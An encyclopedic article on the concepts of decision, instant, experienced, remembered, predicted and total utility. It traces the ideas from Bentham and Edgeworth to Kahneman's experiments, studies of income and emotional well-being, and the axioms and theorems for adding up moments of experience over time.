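# Decision, instant, experienced, remembered and predicted utility

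## Two meanings of the word "utility"

Economists, decision theorists and utilitarian philosophers use "utility" as a measure of how good an outcome is for a person, but the word has had two meanings. For Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, and for nineteenth-century economists, it concerned pleasure and pain. For most economists since then, it has meant the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, which an observer infers from the person's choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) called the first "experienced utility" and the second "decision utility".

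The distinction between the two meanings of "utility" matters to the extent that people do not choose what would feel best to them.

### Bentham's pleasures and pains

Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) starts from the claim that pain and pleasure are mankind's "two sovereign masters". Bentham held both that they point out what people ought to do and that they determine what people will do. Someone could accept one of these claims without the other, for example by thinking that pleasure is the only thing worth having but that people are rather bad at getting it. Bentham accepted both, so he had little reason to distinguish the value of an outcome from its influence on choice.

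Bentham defined utility as the property of an object by which it tends to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. A blanket, for example, has utility, and the warmth it gives is the pleasure. Later writers used the word for the pleasure itself, and "experienced utility" follows that usage.

In a later chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how to measure pleasures and pains. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain taken by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one also considers whether sensations of the same kind or the opposite kind are likely to follow. To judge its effect on a community, one also considers the number of people affected. One then adds up the pleasures for one person, subtracts the pains, repeats this for everybody concerned and takes the overall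 balance. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every moral judgement, but he thought a judgement would be more exact the closer it came to the full procedure.

Bentham offered the ownership of land as evidence that people already reason this way. An estate is valuable because of the pleasures it lets its owner produce and the pains it lets him avert. Its value depends on three of the four circumstances, namely the length of his term, the certainty of his getting possession and the nearness of the date. Bentham admitted that nobody considers the remaining one, intensity, because it depends on the use each owner will make of the land. Elsewhere he was more willing to infer pleasure from preference. If a man would as soon have a pleasure that comes from money as one that does not, Bentham counted the two as equal. The idea that choices can serve as a proxy for feelings is therefore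 much older than modern economics.

### Edgeworth's instrument

Bentham proposed adding up pleasures and pains but gave no unit for measuring them. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons built a mathematical theory of exchange on pleasure and pain. A reviewer in the *Saturday Review* objected that such a theory needs numbers, and that it is meaningless to say someone enjoys a steak one and a quarter times as much as a beer.

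The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth answered this in two ways in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He pointed out that much mathematics needs no numbers. Someone who knows only that one quantity is greater than another, or that it grows at a decreasing rate, can still reason about where it reaches a maximum. But he also thought that precise measurement should at least be conceivable, so he proposed a unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increments as equal. If a person preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, so it would contain at least two noticeable steps and would not be the smallest. Edgeworth compared this argument, which he did not call a proof, to the rule in probability that cases count as equally likely when we are equally undecided between them. People agree to act on that rule without being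 able to give much of a reason for it.

He then asked the reader to imagine an ideal instrument, which he called a hedonimeter, that records the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve on a surface moving at constant speed. The quantity of happiness between two dates is the area between the curve and the zero line (the integral of the curve over time). A perfectly selfish person would maximise that area from now into the indefinite future, while a perfect utilitarian would maximise the sum of such areas over every being that can feel.

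Edgeworth raised several difficulties with his own machine. Thought and feeling may run faster in some states than in others, so an hour by the clock could hold different amounts of experience. If one state is three increments above zero and runs at double speed, and another of the same length is two increments above zero and runs at ordinary speed, their scores should be six and two. He guessed that people combine speed and intensity into a single mark without noticing, much as an examiner does when marking a script. Another difficulty is that a person perceives his own pleasure but can only infer other people's. Edgeworth replied that a less accurate instrument can still give a good average if one takes enough readings. This reduces random error, but it would not help if the inferences were all wrong in the same direction.

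He also noticed that people rate a future pleasure below an equal present one just because it is in the future. So by 1881 the theory already included a gap between the value that guides a choice and the pleasure that follows from it. Edgeworth treated this gap as a mark of imperfect intelligence, which would vanish only in the limit of perfect evolution. *Mathematical Psychics* contains many such evolutionary arguments. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) interprets the whole project as an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science, founded on evolutionary biology and on psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli.

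### How choice replaced feeling

Nobody built the hedonimeter, and economists gradually lost interest in it. In modern usage, as the economist David Friedman puts it in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, to say that an apple has more utility for me than an orange is to say that I will take the apple if offered both. The textbook version starts from axioms about preference. If a person can compare any two options, and never prefers A to B and B to C while preferring C to A, then each option on a finite list can be given a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option always has the larger one. Where only the ranking matters, 2 and 1 serve for the apple and the orange as well as 200 and 1 do. Pleasure plays no part in this construction, and the economist Ulrich Witt remarks that students who meet utility in this form learn almost nothing about its basis in the senses or its connection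 with moral philosophy.

Kahneman and colleagues identify two standard arguments for leaving felt pleasure out. The first is that pleasure is private, so nobody else can observe or measure it. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose the most pleasant ones, and their choices will already contain all the information needed.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. An economist who accepts that pleasure can't be measured has to take it on trust that choices track pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues thought this was the most serious drawback of the change. Economists had assumed that people maximise utility and used the assumption to interpret other facts, so they never tested the assumption itself. With a separate measure of experience, the claim could be tested and might prove false. Kahneman and colleagues expected it to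 be a good approximation in many situations and to fail badly in others.

On measurement, Kahneman and colleagues reply that pleasure is no more private than loudness or felt temperature, which psychologists have long measured. People's reports of how loud a noise seems vary in an orderly way with its physical strength, often as a power function (the reported sensation is proportional to the physical magnitude raised to some fixed exponent), and the functions look much alike from person to person. The same holds for the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is a fair answer to the charge that hedonic reports are random, but a weaker answer to the worry about comparing people, since two people could produce curves of the same shape while one of them felt everything twice as strongly. Kahneman and colleagues did not claim to have solved this problem, only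 that it is technically difficult and "not a hopeless quest".

### The patient with two toasters

Kahneman and colleagues challenged the argument that choices contain all the information with an example they credit to the economist Paul Romer. A patient with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock evidently hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and is again indifferent between the toasters.

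The shock visibly hurts the patient, but he does not remember the pain, so he does not expect it and it does not affect which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An economist who had only a complete record of his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

The example shows that a record of choices is not enough to work out how outcomes feel, because a false belief can produce the same record as real indifference. It does not show that a well-informed person would choose badly. The patient believes the two appliances are identical, and he would presumably avoid the left-hand one if it had a warning label. His choices therefore arguably do reveal what he values, provided that the observer also knows what he believes.

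Kahneman and colleagues had some evidence for this from ordinary people. In one experiment, most volunteers chose to repeat a longer painful immersion of a hand in cold water rather than a shorter one, although most answered correctly when asked how long each had lasted. If such results hold up, the amnesic differs from other people only in degree.

### The terms

Two terms are not enough once memory and expectation come between feeling and choosing. Kahneman and colleagues start with instant utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is. It corresponds to intensity in Bentham and to the height of the curve in Edgeworth. But people mostly care about things that last, such as a medical procedure, or a safari in Kenya together with the later evenings of showing slides and telling stories about it. Kahneman and colleagues call these temporally extended outcomes. Each consists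 of one or more episodes, not necessarily adjacent in time, that are judged as a whole. Its utility profile is the record of instant utility at each of its moments, which is roughly what Edgeworth's machine would have recorded.

The safari illustrates the other terms. Predicted utility is the traveller's belief, before leaving, about how enjoyable the trip will be. Each moment of the trip and of the slide shows has its own instant utility, and someone with the full profile of these moments could calculate the total utility of the whole experience. Remembered utility is the traveller's overall judgement when asked a year later. The price the traveller would pay to go again is evidence of decision utility. These could all agree, and experiments can test whether they do.

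| Concept | What it measures | Who assigns it | When | From what data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How pleasant or unpleasant one moment is | The person having the experience, or a recording instrument | At that moment | Immediate reports; bodily signs such as facial expression |
| Total utility | The value of a whole utility profile | Anyone who has the profile and applies the rules | At any time, since the date of the evaluation makes no difference | The instant utility of every moment in the outcome |
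| Remembered utility | How good or bad a past outcome was overall | The person who lived through it | Afterwards | Later ratings and rankings; emotion at reminders; a tendency to approach or avoid a repeat |
| Predicted utility | The experienced utility that a person expects from a future outcome | The person who makes the forecast | Beforehand | Stated expectations |
| Decision utility | The weight of an outcome in a choice | An observer, who infers it | From choices, whenever the person makes them | Choices between options; willingness to pay |

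Kahneman and colleagues class remembered utility, like instant utility, as a form of experienced utility, on the grounds that people can report an experience either while it happens or in retrospect. This is a little confusing, because a verdict on last year's holiday is a judgement about the feelings the holiday produced. They also use the term inconsistently, writing that the volunteers in their experiments failed to maximise experienced utility but may have maximised remembered utility. This makes sense only if "experienced" means the pleasure or pain as felt, which is the clearer use of the phrase.

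The data for remembered utility also overlap with the data for decision utility. If a person avoids a restaurant, that might count as evidence of a bad memory or as a choice. A test of whether choices follow memories is therefore circular unless researchers measure the memory in some other way, such as by asking for a rating.

Total utility is the only normative term in the table. The others describe an actual person's feeling, verdict, expectation or disposition to choose. Total utility is the value that an outcome ought to have, given its profile and a set of rules for combining moments. Kahneman and colleagues use a few axioms to derive the rule that the moments should be added up over time. They compare the rules to those of grammar or deductive reasoning, which people usually follow but sometimes break. For economists who associate norms only with decisions, they suggest reading total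 utility as what a benevolent social planner would try to maximise. On either reading, a remembered utility that differs from total utility counts as a mistake only for someone who accepts the rules.

Their analysis covers only situations where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant standard for judging outcomes, so they were not claiming that pleasure is all that matters. Bentham needed no such judgement, and much of the later dispute over welfare is about how often it is justified.

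## Instant utility: the pleasure or pain of a moment

In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe instant utility as the true answer to the question "how good or bad is your experience now?" They take a moment to last about three seconds at most, so a waking day has about 20,000 moments and a seventy-year life has more than 500 million. Almost all of these leave no memory, so researchers have to ask about them at the time or find a good substitute for doing so.

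Kahneman and colleagues infer the functions of pleasure and pain from the biological conditions under which people feel them. Pleasure is a "go" signal, which keeps an animal doing something useful, such as eating sweet food. Pain is a "stop" signal, which makes a person take the weight off an injured foot. These signals have to change with the body's current needs. Salt tastes better to someone who is short of sodium, and food gives less and less pleasure during a meal until, past fullness, it gives none or becomes unpleasant. Instant utility therefore belongs to a moment rather than an object, since the same food can be delicious at noon and disgusting an hour later.

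Biology only partly determines what people find pleasant. People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, and an embarrassing memory can spoil a moment without any outside cause. Pleasure and pain also do not fully determine what a person does. A patient in a dentist's chair feels pain but stays because he wants healthy teeth next year. This is one reason to measure instant utility directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

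### A scale with a zero

The orderly ratings of sugar solutions and electric shocks suggest that people can measure pleasure and pain, and felt temperature suggests where the scale should have its zero. Hot and cold differ in kind, as pleasure and distress do, so a scale from very hot to very cold is two scales joined at the point where a person feels neither. In a standard demonstration, a person keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually the person reports that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, although the water temperatures differ. Kahneman and colleagues think that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is just as distinctive a feeling, and that researchers can use it to match one person's ratings at different times and even to help compare different people.

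A shared zero allows some comparisons between people, such as the proportion of the day each spends feeling bad, but it does not give them a common unit. Two thermometers can both read zero at the freezing point of water while the degrees on one are twice the size of the degrees on the other. A shared zero may also help with a problem that Kahneman raised in *Objective happiness*. When people's circumstances change, their ratings often drift back towards the old level, which looks as if their feelings have adapted. Kahneman suspected that in some cases only their standards have changed, so that they now need more before they call themselves satisfied. If neutral means the same thing before and after, a count of pleasant and unpleasant moments is less affected by such a change in standards than a satisfaction score.

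What researchers can do with the ratings depends on whether the measurement is ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal measurement requires only that a person can tell which of any two moments is better. Only the order of the numbers is then meaningful, along with their sign if the scale has a zero. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, gives the example of two bad moments rated −3 and −6, which could be described equally well by −3 and −8. Cardinal measurement requires that the differences between the numbers also be meaningful.

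A neutral point matters when episodes last for different lengths of time. Suppose a woman rates every minute of two train journeys as 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and one journey takes an hour while the other takes two. If 3 means mildly pleasant, the longer journey contains more pleasure, but if it means mildly unpleasant, the longer journey is worse. Her ratings put every pair of moments in the right order, but without a neutral point they don't show which journey was better.

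Ordinal ratings with a zero point are still not enough to compare a more intense episode with a longer one. Ten minutes at −6 add up to −60 and twenty-five minutes at −3 add up to −75, so the longer episode looks worse. But ordinal measurement allows us to relabel −6 as −8, and then the shorter episode adds up to −80 and looks worse. Adding up moments requires either cardinal ratings or a further judgement about how intensity trades off against time.

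Kahneman and Riis point out that many comparisons between groups don't require knowing how far apart the levels on the scale are. If one group spends less of its time than another below every level, its average is higher however we space the levels. The spacing matters only when one group spends less time below some levels but more below others, and they think this is rare. But their method assumes that a rating of 4 means the same for both groups, which is a stronger requirement than a shared zero.

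### Recording moments

Laboratory episodes are short enough for people to report their feelings continuously. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants watched sixteen short film clips without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. While watching, they moved a sliding knob that controlled an array of coloured lights to give a running record of how they felt. Their discomfort tended to grow during the unpleasant clips.

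In the cold-water experiment, 32 volunteers used a "discomfort meter" from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable pain). During the last thirty seconds of the longer immersion, the experimenter warmed the water from 14°C to 15°C without telling them. Twenty-one volunteers recorded a fall of two points or more, and their average reading fell from 8.5 to 4.4. The other eleven recorded no significant fall, either because they felt no relief or perhaps because they used the meter poorly. The two groups later differed in which immersion they chose to repeat, which suggests that the readings reflected a real difference in what they felt.

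Some patients having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute, while an observer rated it for others. Reporting a feeling might change it. Kahneman and colleagues found that reporting feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people later judged it. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because those judgments could stay the same even if the feelings during the episode had changed.

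People can't work a slider all day, so for ordinary life researchers use experience sampling. A beeper or phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. Because the moments are random, the proportion of reports at a given level estimates the proportion of waking time a person spends at that level. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1,725,994 such reports from 33,391 employed American adults, about fifty each. They answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The drawback is that only some people will put up with the interruptions, and Killingsworth knew of no experience-sampling study, including his own, with a representative sample.

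Kahneman and several collaborators introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004 as a cheaper substitute for experience sampling. Respondents write a short diary of the previous day, divided into episodes, to revive their memories of it. For each episode they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where, and with whom. They then rate how they felt during it on several scales, such as happy, friendly, frustrated, worried and criticised, each from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

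According to Kahneman and Riis, 1,018 working women in Texas took part in the first large study. Their average enjoyment was 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when their only recorded activity was dealing with their boss. At work, enjoyment averaged 3.96 for women under little time pressure and 2.88 for women under a lot. Women who slept very well averaged 4.05 over the whole day, against 2.80 for those who slept very badly. Income had much less to do with enjoyment, with a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.20 between income and general life satisfaction. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but reported slightly better moods.

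The overall distribution of these ratings, and its rise and fall over the day, matched earlier results from experience sampling. This is good evidence that the ratings can be trusted for groups, but it does not show that a particular woman's account of yesterday's commute agrees with what she would have reported in the car. The method also asks for one number per feeling for each episode, so each rating requires her to remember and summarize what she felt. Kahneman and Riis reply that people can report past feelings accurately when they first recall a specific, recent episode.

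Bodily measures of feeling could avoid relying on memory or language. Kahneman and Riis thought the most promising was the difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the front of the brain, which the neuroscientist Richard Davidson had developed as a measure of the balance between good and bad feeling. They proposed using it to test whether the French, who report lower life satisfaction than Americans, actually feel worse or only describe themselves more gloomily. The measure could help correct for national differences in how people describe their feelings, but it cannot replace reports altogether, since researchers accept it partly because it agrees with them.

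### Income and daily emotion

Two groups of researchers studied whether richer people feel better from day to day, but they used different questions and got different answers. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. The survey asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had experienced certain feelings during a lot of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton combined happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into one score, and worry and sadness into another. Both scores improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped improving, while people's overall evaluation of their lives kept rising. The $75,000 figure was the midpoint of an income band that ran from $60,000 to $90,000.

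Killingsworth found no such plateau. In his data, momentary feeling rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above. He suggested that the yes-or-no questions in the studies that found a plateau could not measure further improvement. In those studies, over 70 per cent of responses from even the poorest people were already at the top of the scale for positive feelings, compared with 5.5 per cent of responses in his own.

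Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the conflict together, without Deaton and with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed the experience-sampling data, looking separately at unhappy and happy people within each income band. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at four points in the lower part of the happiness distribution.

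| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. For people in the middle it kept rising at the same rate, and for the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Averaging these patterns together produced Killingsworth's straight line.

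Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness, although Kahneman and Deaton had taken them to measure happiness in general. Killingsworth's group compared the questions to a test that healthy elderly people pass easily, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but cannot distinguish a sharp mind from an average one. Among people with high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89 per cent of the maximum. If Kahneman and Deaton had called their variable unhappiness, they could have correctly concluded that unhappiness stops falling at a certain income, but they would have had no grounds for claims about happy people.

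The crude questions about yesterday located the plateau at about the right income, once adjusted for inflation, and for about the right share of people. They failed only where the answer scale left no room to record differences. Killingsworth had better data but also made a mistake, because he looked only at averages and so missed the change in the shape of the distribution.

Happiness varies only slightly with income. The correlation between income and average momentary happiness was 0.09, and the median person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier, out of 100, than the median person with $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. All these studies compare different people at one time, so they do not show how a pay rise would change anyone's happiness.

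Later work has not fully settled the shape of the curve. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, presented evidence for a plateau, but at around $200,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American time-use data and a German household panel that found no relation between income and daily happiness, which is not very surprising if the true relation is weak. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a more recent study of 33 European countries, found that emotional well-being rose with GDP, both between countries and within countries over time. The researchers used several questions with graded answers, and they suggest that earlier weak results came partly from poorer measures. They do not claim that economic growth caused the improvement.

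### Whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one line

Killingsworth also asked about twelve separate feelings, including pride, interest, boredom and fear. Below $80,000, higher income was associated mainly with fewer negative feelings, and above $80,000 mainly with more positive ones. A single scale from very bad to very good would hide this difference. Such a scale would have a more serious problem if good and bad feelings were not opposites at all.

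Adler reviews evidence that pleasure and pain are not opposite ends of a single scale. They arise in separate brain regions, which can be active together. When people describe their present state, words such as "upset" and "nervous" are surprisingly uncorrelated with words such as "excited" and "proud". People can also tell by introspection that some moments are both painful and pleasant, as nostalgia often is. It is hard to assign an instant utility to such a moment, because the formal theory allows only positive, negative and neutral values.

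Kahneman replied that mixed moments are uncommon because the two systems inhibit each other. For example, people startle less at a loud noise while looking at pleasant pictures, and more while looking at disgusting ones. Adler thinks the rarity of mixed feelings is open to dispute. Kahneman also suggested that the brain may compute the difference between the two systems, so that even a mixed moment is good or bad on balance. Adler asks whether an hour of bittersweet feeling, with equal pleasure and pain, would then be worth exactly the same as an hour of feeling nothing in particular. It is hard to see how brain recordings could answer that, because it is a question about value.

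Kahneman and Riis defend the single scale differently, arguing that animals constantly have to choose between approaching and avoiding, often with conflicting tendencies, and could not do so without a common scale for comparing experiences. They therefore suggest asking people whether they are impatient for their present situation to end or would like it to go on. People can answer this about boredom, a headache, a concert or intense absorption in work.

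Asking whether someone wants an experience to continue has two weaknesses as a measure of feeling. Kahneman and Riis acknowledge that the answer also depends on what the person expects next, so somebody might want a dull meeting to continue because an unpleasant one follows it. The question also measures a wish, and people can want what they do not enjoy. People have to choose between experiences, which shows that they can weigh them against each other when they act, but this supports a single scale for decision utility more directly than for instant utility. Kahneman and Riis also recommend recording many feelings separately, since anger, boredom and humiliation have different causes and consequences, and treating the overall score as a useful summary.

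### What a pain rating leaves out

A measure of instant utility should be comprehensive, meaning that it captures everything that makes the moment good or bad. Pain ratings during a colonoscopy can fall short of this because patients may also feel fear, hope or even curiosity. Zero on a pain scale means no pain, not "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", so a frightened patient between two spasms may truthfully report no pain and still be having a very bad moment.

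People may omit some of their feelings even when the question is broad. A party guest who is asked how happy he is may answer about the party and leave out his worry about a medical test. His instant utility includes the worry, whatever its cause.

In a short and intense episode such as a colonoscopy, pain probably dominates other feelings, so ignoring them may not matter much. It also matters less when researchers compare two similar episodes, because equal fear in both cancels out. But if fear builds during a procedure, a record of pain alone will understate how much worse a longer procedure is. Asking about the moment as a whole, as Killingsworth did, avoids this gap. But respondents must then weigh headaches, guilt, music and hope against one another in a few seconds, which Kahneman and Riis thought might be too much to ask of people untrained in introspection.

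## Total utility: adding up moments over time

Judging how bad a medical procedure was as a whole requires a rule for combining the patient's minute-by-minute ratings. Edgeworth's rule was to take the area between the curve of ratings over time and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues instead started from a few axioms about how the value of a whole should depend on its parts. They proved that anyone who accepts these axioms must add up the moments in roughly Edgeworth's way, so a reader who disagrees with the result can ask which axiom to reject.

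A utility profile is a function f, where f(t) is the instant utility at time t. We can concatenate two profiles by joining them end to end. If f lasts ten minutes and g lasts five, the concatenated profile f & g follows f for the first ten minutes and g for the last five. A patient who has two colonoscopies on separate days has a single profile for both, which leaves out the days in between.

Every profile starts at time zero, so it contains no dates. The scale also has to mean the same thing throughout. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this is unlikely when the situations differ radically, as with a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

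### The axioms

In the table, f ≽ g means that f has at least as much total utility as g, f ≻ g means that f has more, and f ~ g means that they have the same amount.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral concatenation | Adding neutral time does not change total utility | f & n ~ f ~ n & f, where n(t) = 0 throughout |
| Monotonicity in instant utility | Making any moment better never makes the whole worse | If f and g last equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
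| Monotonicity in total utility | Replacing one part by a better part makes the whole better | If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, and likewise for ≻ |
| Cardinality | Raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time does not change their order | If f ≽ g, and we add a constant c to each over a period of length s, the new profiles keep that order |

Neutral concatenation lets us compare profiles of different lengths, and it rules out judging an episode by its average. If the patient spends ten minutes at −6 and then ten minutes feeling neither good nor bad, his average rises from −6 to −3, although nothing good has happened to him. A neutral hour can be a waste, but only because the person could have spent it on something better.

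Kahneman defined objective happiness as an average over a period. This is harmless when the periods are equally long, as when researchers compare one person's day with another's, because averages and totals then give the same ranking.

The adding rule depends mainly on the axiom of monotonicity in total utility. Under this axiom, if one afternoon is better than another, it remains better whatever the person felt that morning or will feel that evening. The afternoon's own profile must therefore include everything that affects how good the afternoon is.

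### The theorems

Theorem 1 concerns the first three axioms. They hold if and only if there is a value function v, which never decreases and has v(0) = 0, such that profiles rank in the order of

∫ v(f(t)) dt.

The theorem requires only that the original ratings be ordinal and have a meaningful zero. The value function turns them into amounts that can sensibly be added over time, and the axioms determine these amounts except for the choice of unit.

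The axioms do not determine which value function is right, so someone has to judge how intensity trades off against duration. In an example from Mitrouchev's *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), a social planner judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. The value of −5 is then twice the value of −3. Health economists similarly use time to measure value. In an example from Kahneman and Riis, if ten years on dialysis are judged to be worth eight years in perfect health, a year on dialysis has 0.8 of the value of a healthy year.

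Theorem 2 replaces monotonicity in total utility with cardinality. Neutral concatenation, monotonicity in instant utility and cardinality hold if and only if profiles rank in the order of

∫ f(t) dt.

Here the ratings can be summed directly. Both theorems concern only the ranking of profiles. If we also assume that the total utility of two joined profiles is the sum of their separate totals, then total utility equals the integral itself. Both theorems also require continuity, which means that a small enough change in a profile cannot reverse a strict ranking.

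The proof of Theorem 1 starts by making all profiles equally long. Adding neutral time doesn't change a profile's rank, so we can pad every profile with zeros up to some maximum duration. Monotonicity in total utility then makes the ranking separable at both ends. If two padded profiles begin in the same way, their ranking depends only on how they continue, and if they end in the same way, it depends only on how they begin.

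We can divide the maximum duration into n equal slots, where n is at least three, and consider profiles that stay at one level within each slot, written as lists of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ). Every slot must matter to the ranking. A stretch at level x surrounded by neutral time has the same total utility wherever it falls, so if one slot did not matter, none would. We could then turn a uniformly good profile into a uniformly bad one, slot by slot, without making it worse.

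Kahneman and colleagues then use a result that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968. If a continuous ranking is separable at both ends and at least three slots matter, it is separable for every combination of slots, and a sum V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) represents it. Two slots would not be enough, because separability would then require only that improving one slot improves the whole, whatever the other contains, and many non-additive rules satisfy this.

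The stretches (x, 0, …, 0) and (0, x, …, 0) differ only in where the neutral time falls, so they have equal total utility. The functions V₁ to Vₙ must therefore all be the same once we set each to zero at the neutral level, and no time of day gets more weight than another. Dividing the shared function by the length of a slot gives v, which never decreases because total utility is monotonic in instant utility. Narrower slots approximate any profile as closely as we like, and continuity extends the result to all profiles.

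The last step in proving Theorem 2 is to show that v is a straight line. Two copies of a profile that spends its first half at level x and its second half at zero are tied. By cardinality, they remain tied if we raise the second half of one copy by e and the first half of the other by e, so v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e). A function that never decreases and satisfies this equation for every x and e must be a straight line through zero.

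The cardinality axiom combines a claim about measurement with a judgement that equal steps in feeling are worth equal amounts of time. Suppose a patient's ratings are cardinal in the psychological sense that the step from 0 to −3 feels as large as the step from −3 to −6. He might still think one minute at −6 is worse than two minutes at −3, because he believes severe pain matters out of proportion to its intensity. He would then be rejecting the axiom without being mistaken about his feelings.

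Theorem 1 implies that total utility depends only on how much time is spent at each level of instant utility, not on the order of the moments. Experience sampling relies on this, because researchers count the reports at each level and ignore their sequence.

### Three painful profiles

The table compares three invented profiles. A is ten minutes at −6, B is A followed by five more minutes at −2, and C is thirty minutes at −3. The table gives their totals under plain addition and under a value function that squares the pain rating and keeps the minus sign, so that v(−6) = −36.

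| Profile | Contents | Plain sum | Sum with v(u) = −u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes at −6 | −60 | −360 |
| B | 10 minutes at −6, then 5 minutes at −2 | −70 | −380 |
| C | 30 minutes at −3 | −90 | −270 |

C is worse than A if we simply add up the pain, but better if we square each minute's pain before adding. Since C lasts three times as long as A, it is better only if a minute at −6 is more than three times as bad as a minute at −3. It is twice as bad under plain addition and four times as bad with squares. The first three axioms allow either answer, so a patient who prefers C to A has not violated any of them.

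B cannot be better than A under any permitted value function. By neutral concatenation, A followed by five neutral minutes is as good as A alone. B has the same first ten minutes, but its last five are at −2 instead of 0, so by monotonicity in instant utility it is no better. B's total utility differs from A's by 5 × v(−2), which cannot be positive because v never decreases and v(0) = 0. B is worse than A unless v(−2) = 0, which would mean counting mild discomfort as no worse than feeling nothing.

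This is an instance of temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a wholly unpleasant period cannot raise total utility and adding a wholly pleasant one cannot lower it. The principle follows from the first two axioms alone, so comparing A with B requires no assumption about the size of the steps on the scale, the trade-off between intensity and duration, or whether order matters.

Kahneman's experiments used pairs like A and B for this reason. In the cold-water experiment, the longer immersion was the shorter one plus some extra pain. If the researchers had offered A and C, a volunteer could have chosen C because they weighed intense pain heavily. But that can't explain a preference for B, which many people have in practice.

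Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) wrote that temporal monotonicity has "the force of a logical principle". This is slightly too strong, since someone who judges episodes by their average can rank every episode consistently. However, he would have to accept that a dentist can improve a painful appointment by extending it with milder pain, which hardly anyone would say when asked directly.

If moments are added, mild discomfort that lasts long enough is worse than any short agony, provided mild discomfort counts at all. With squared pain, 361 minutes at −1 total −361, which is worse than A. A steeper value function raises the number of minutes needed but cannot remove the trade-off. Some people will see this as a reason to doubt the axioms, although six hours of continuous discomfort may be worse than it sounds.

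Similar arithmetic applies to mixtures of pleasure and pain. If an hour of pleasure leads to ten hours of distress, the whole is good only if the pleasure is on average more than ten times as intense as the distress, as measured by v. Kahneman and colleagues guess, without offering evidence, that addicts who do not regret their addiction judge it by the intensity of its pleasures and neglect how little time these take up.

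### Tennis, then a walk

The separability axiom concerns instant utilities, so it allows one activity to affect the enjoyment of another. Kahneman and colleagues accept that separability would be unreasonable for activities. In their example, whether a strenuous walk or a book is better for the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. If tennis makes the walk exhausting, the ratings during the walk will be low, so the profile already includes the effect. Kahneman and Riis make the same point about a rich lunch and a game of tennis, where the order matters because it changes how each one feels.

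Mitrouchev, who considers separability perhaps the most problematic of the axioms, gives a similar example. John rates a football match at 6 and the beer after it at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he has to run on a full stomach, and he rates the beer at 5 and the match at −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how the order can fail to affect John's total utility. The order does affect it, but by changing what John feels, and the axiom applies only when the same feelings occur in a different order. The example would count against separability if John felt 6 and then 7 on one day, 7 and then 6 on the other, and we still thought one day was better.

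Kahneman tried to isolate this case with a thought experiment. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and dies immediately afterwards. This is better for him than winning them in the reverse order, because $500 is hardly exciting to someone who has just won $10,000. But if we know only that the man had two pleasant experiences before he died, one much more pleasant than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev finds the role of the death unclear. Presumably it excludes later effects, such as fond memories, which might differ between the two orders.

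The reply may be too convenient, because a defender can answer any example of an interaction between two experiences by saying that instant utility already includes it. If nothing could count as a counterexample, the defence would be empty. Kahneman and colleagues compare their approach to that of the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who made preferences separable by redefining the things people consume as combinations of present and past consumption.

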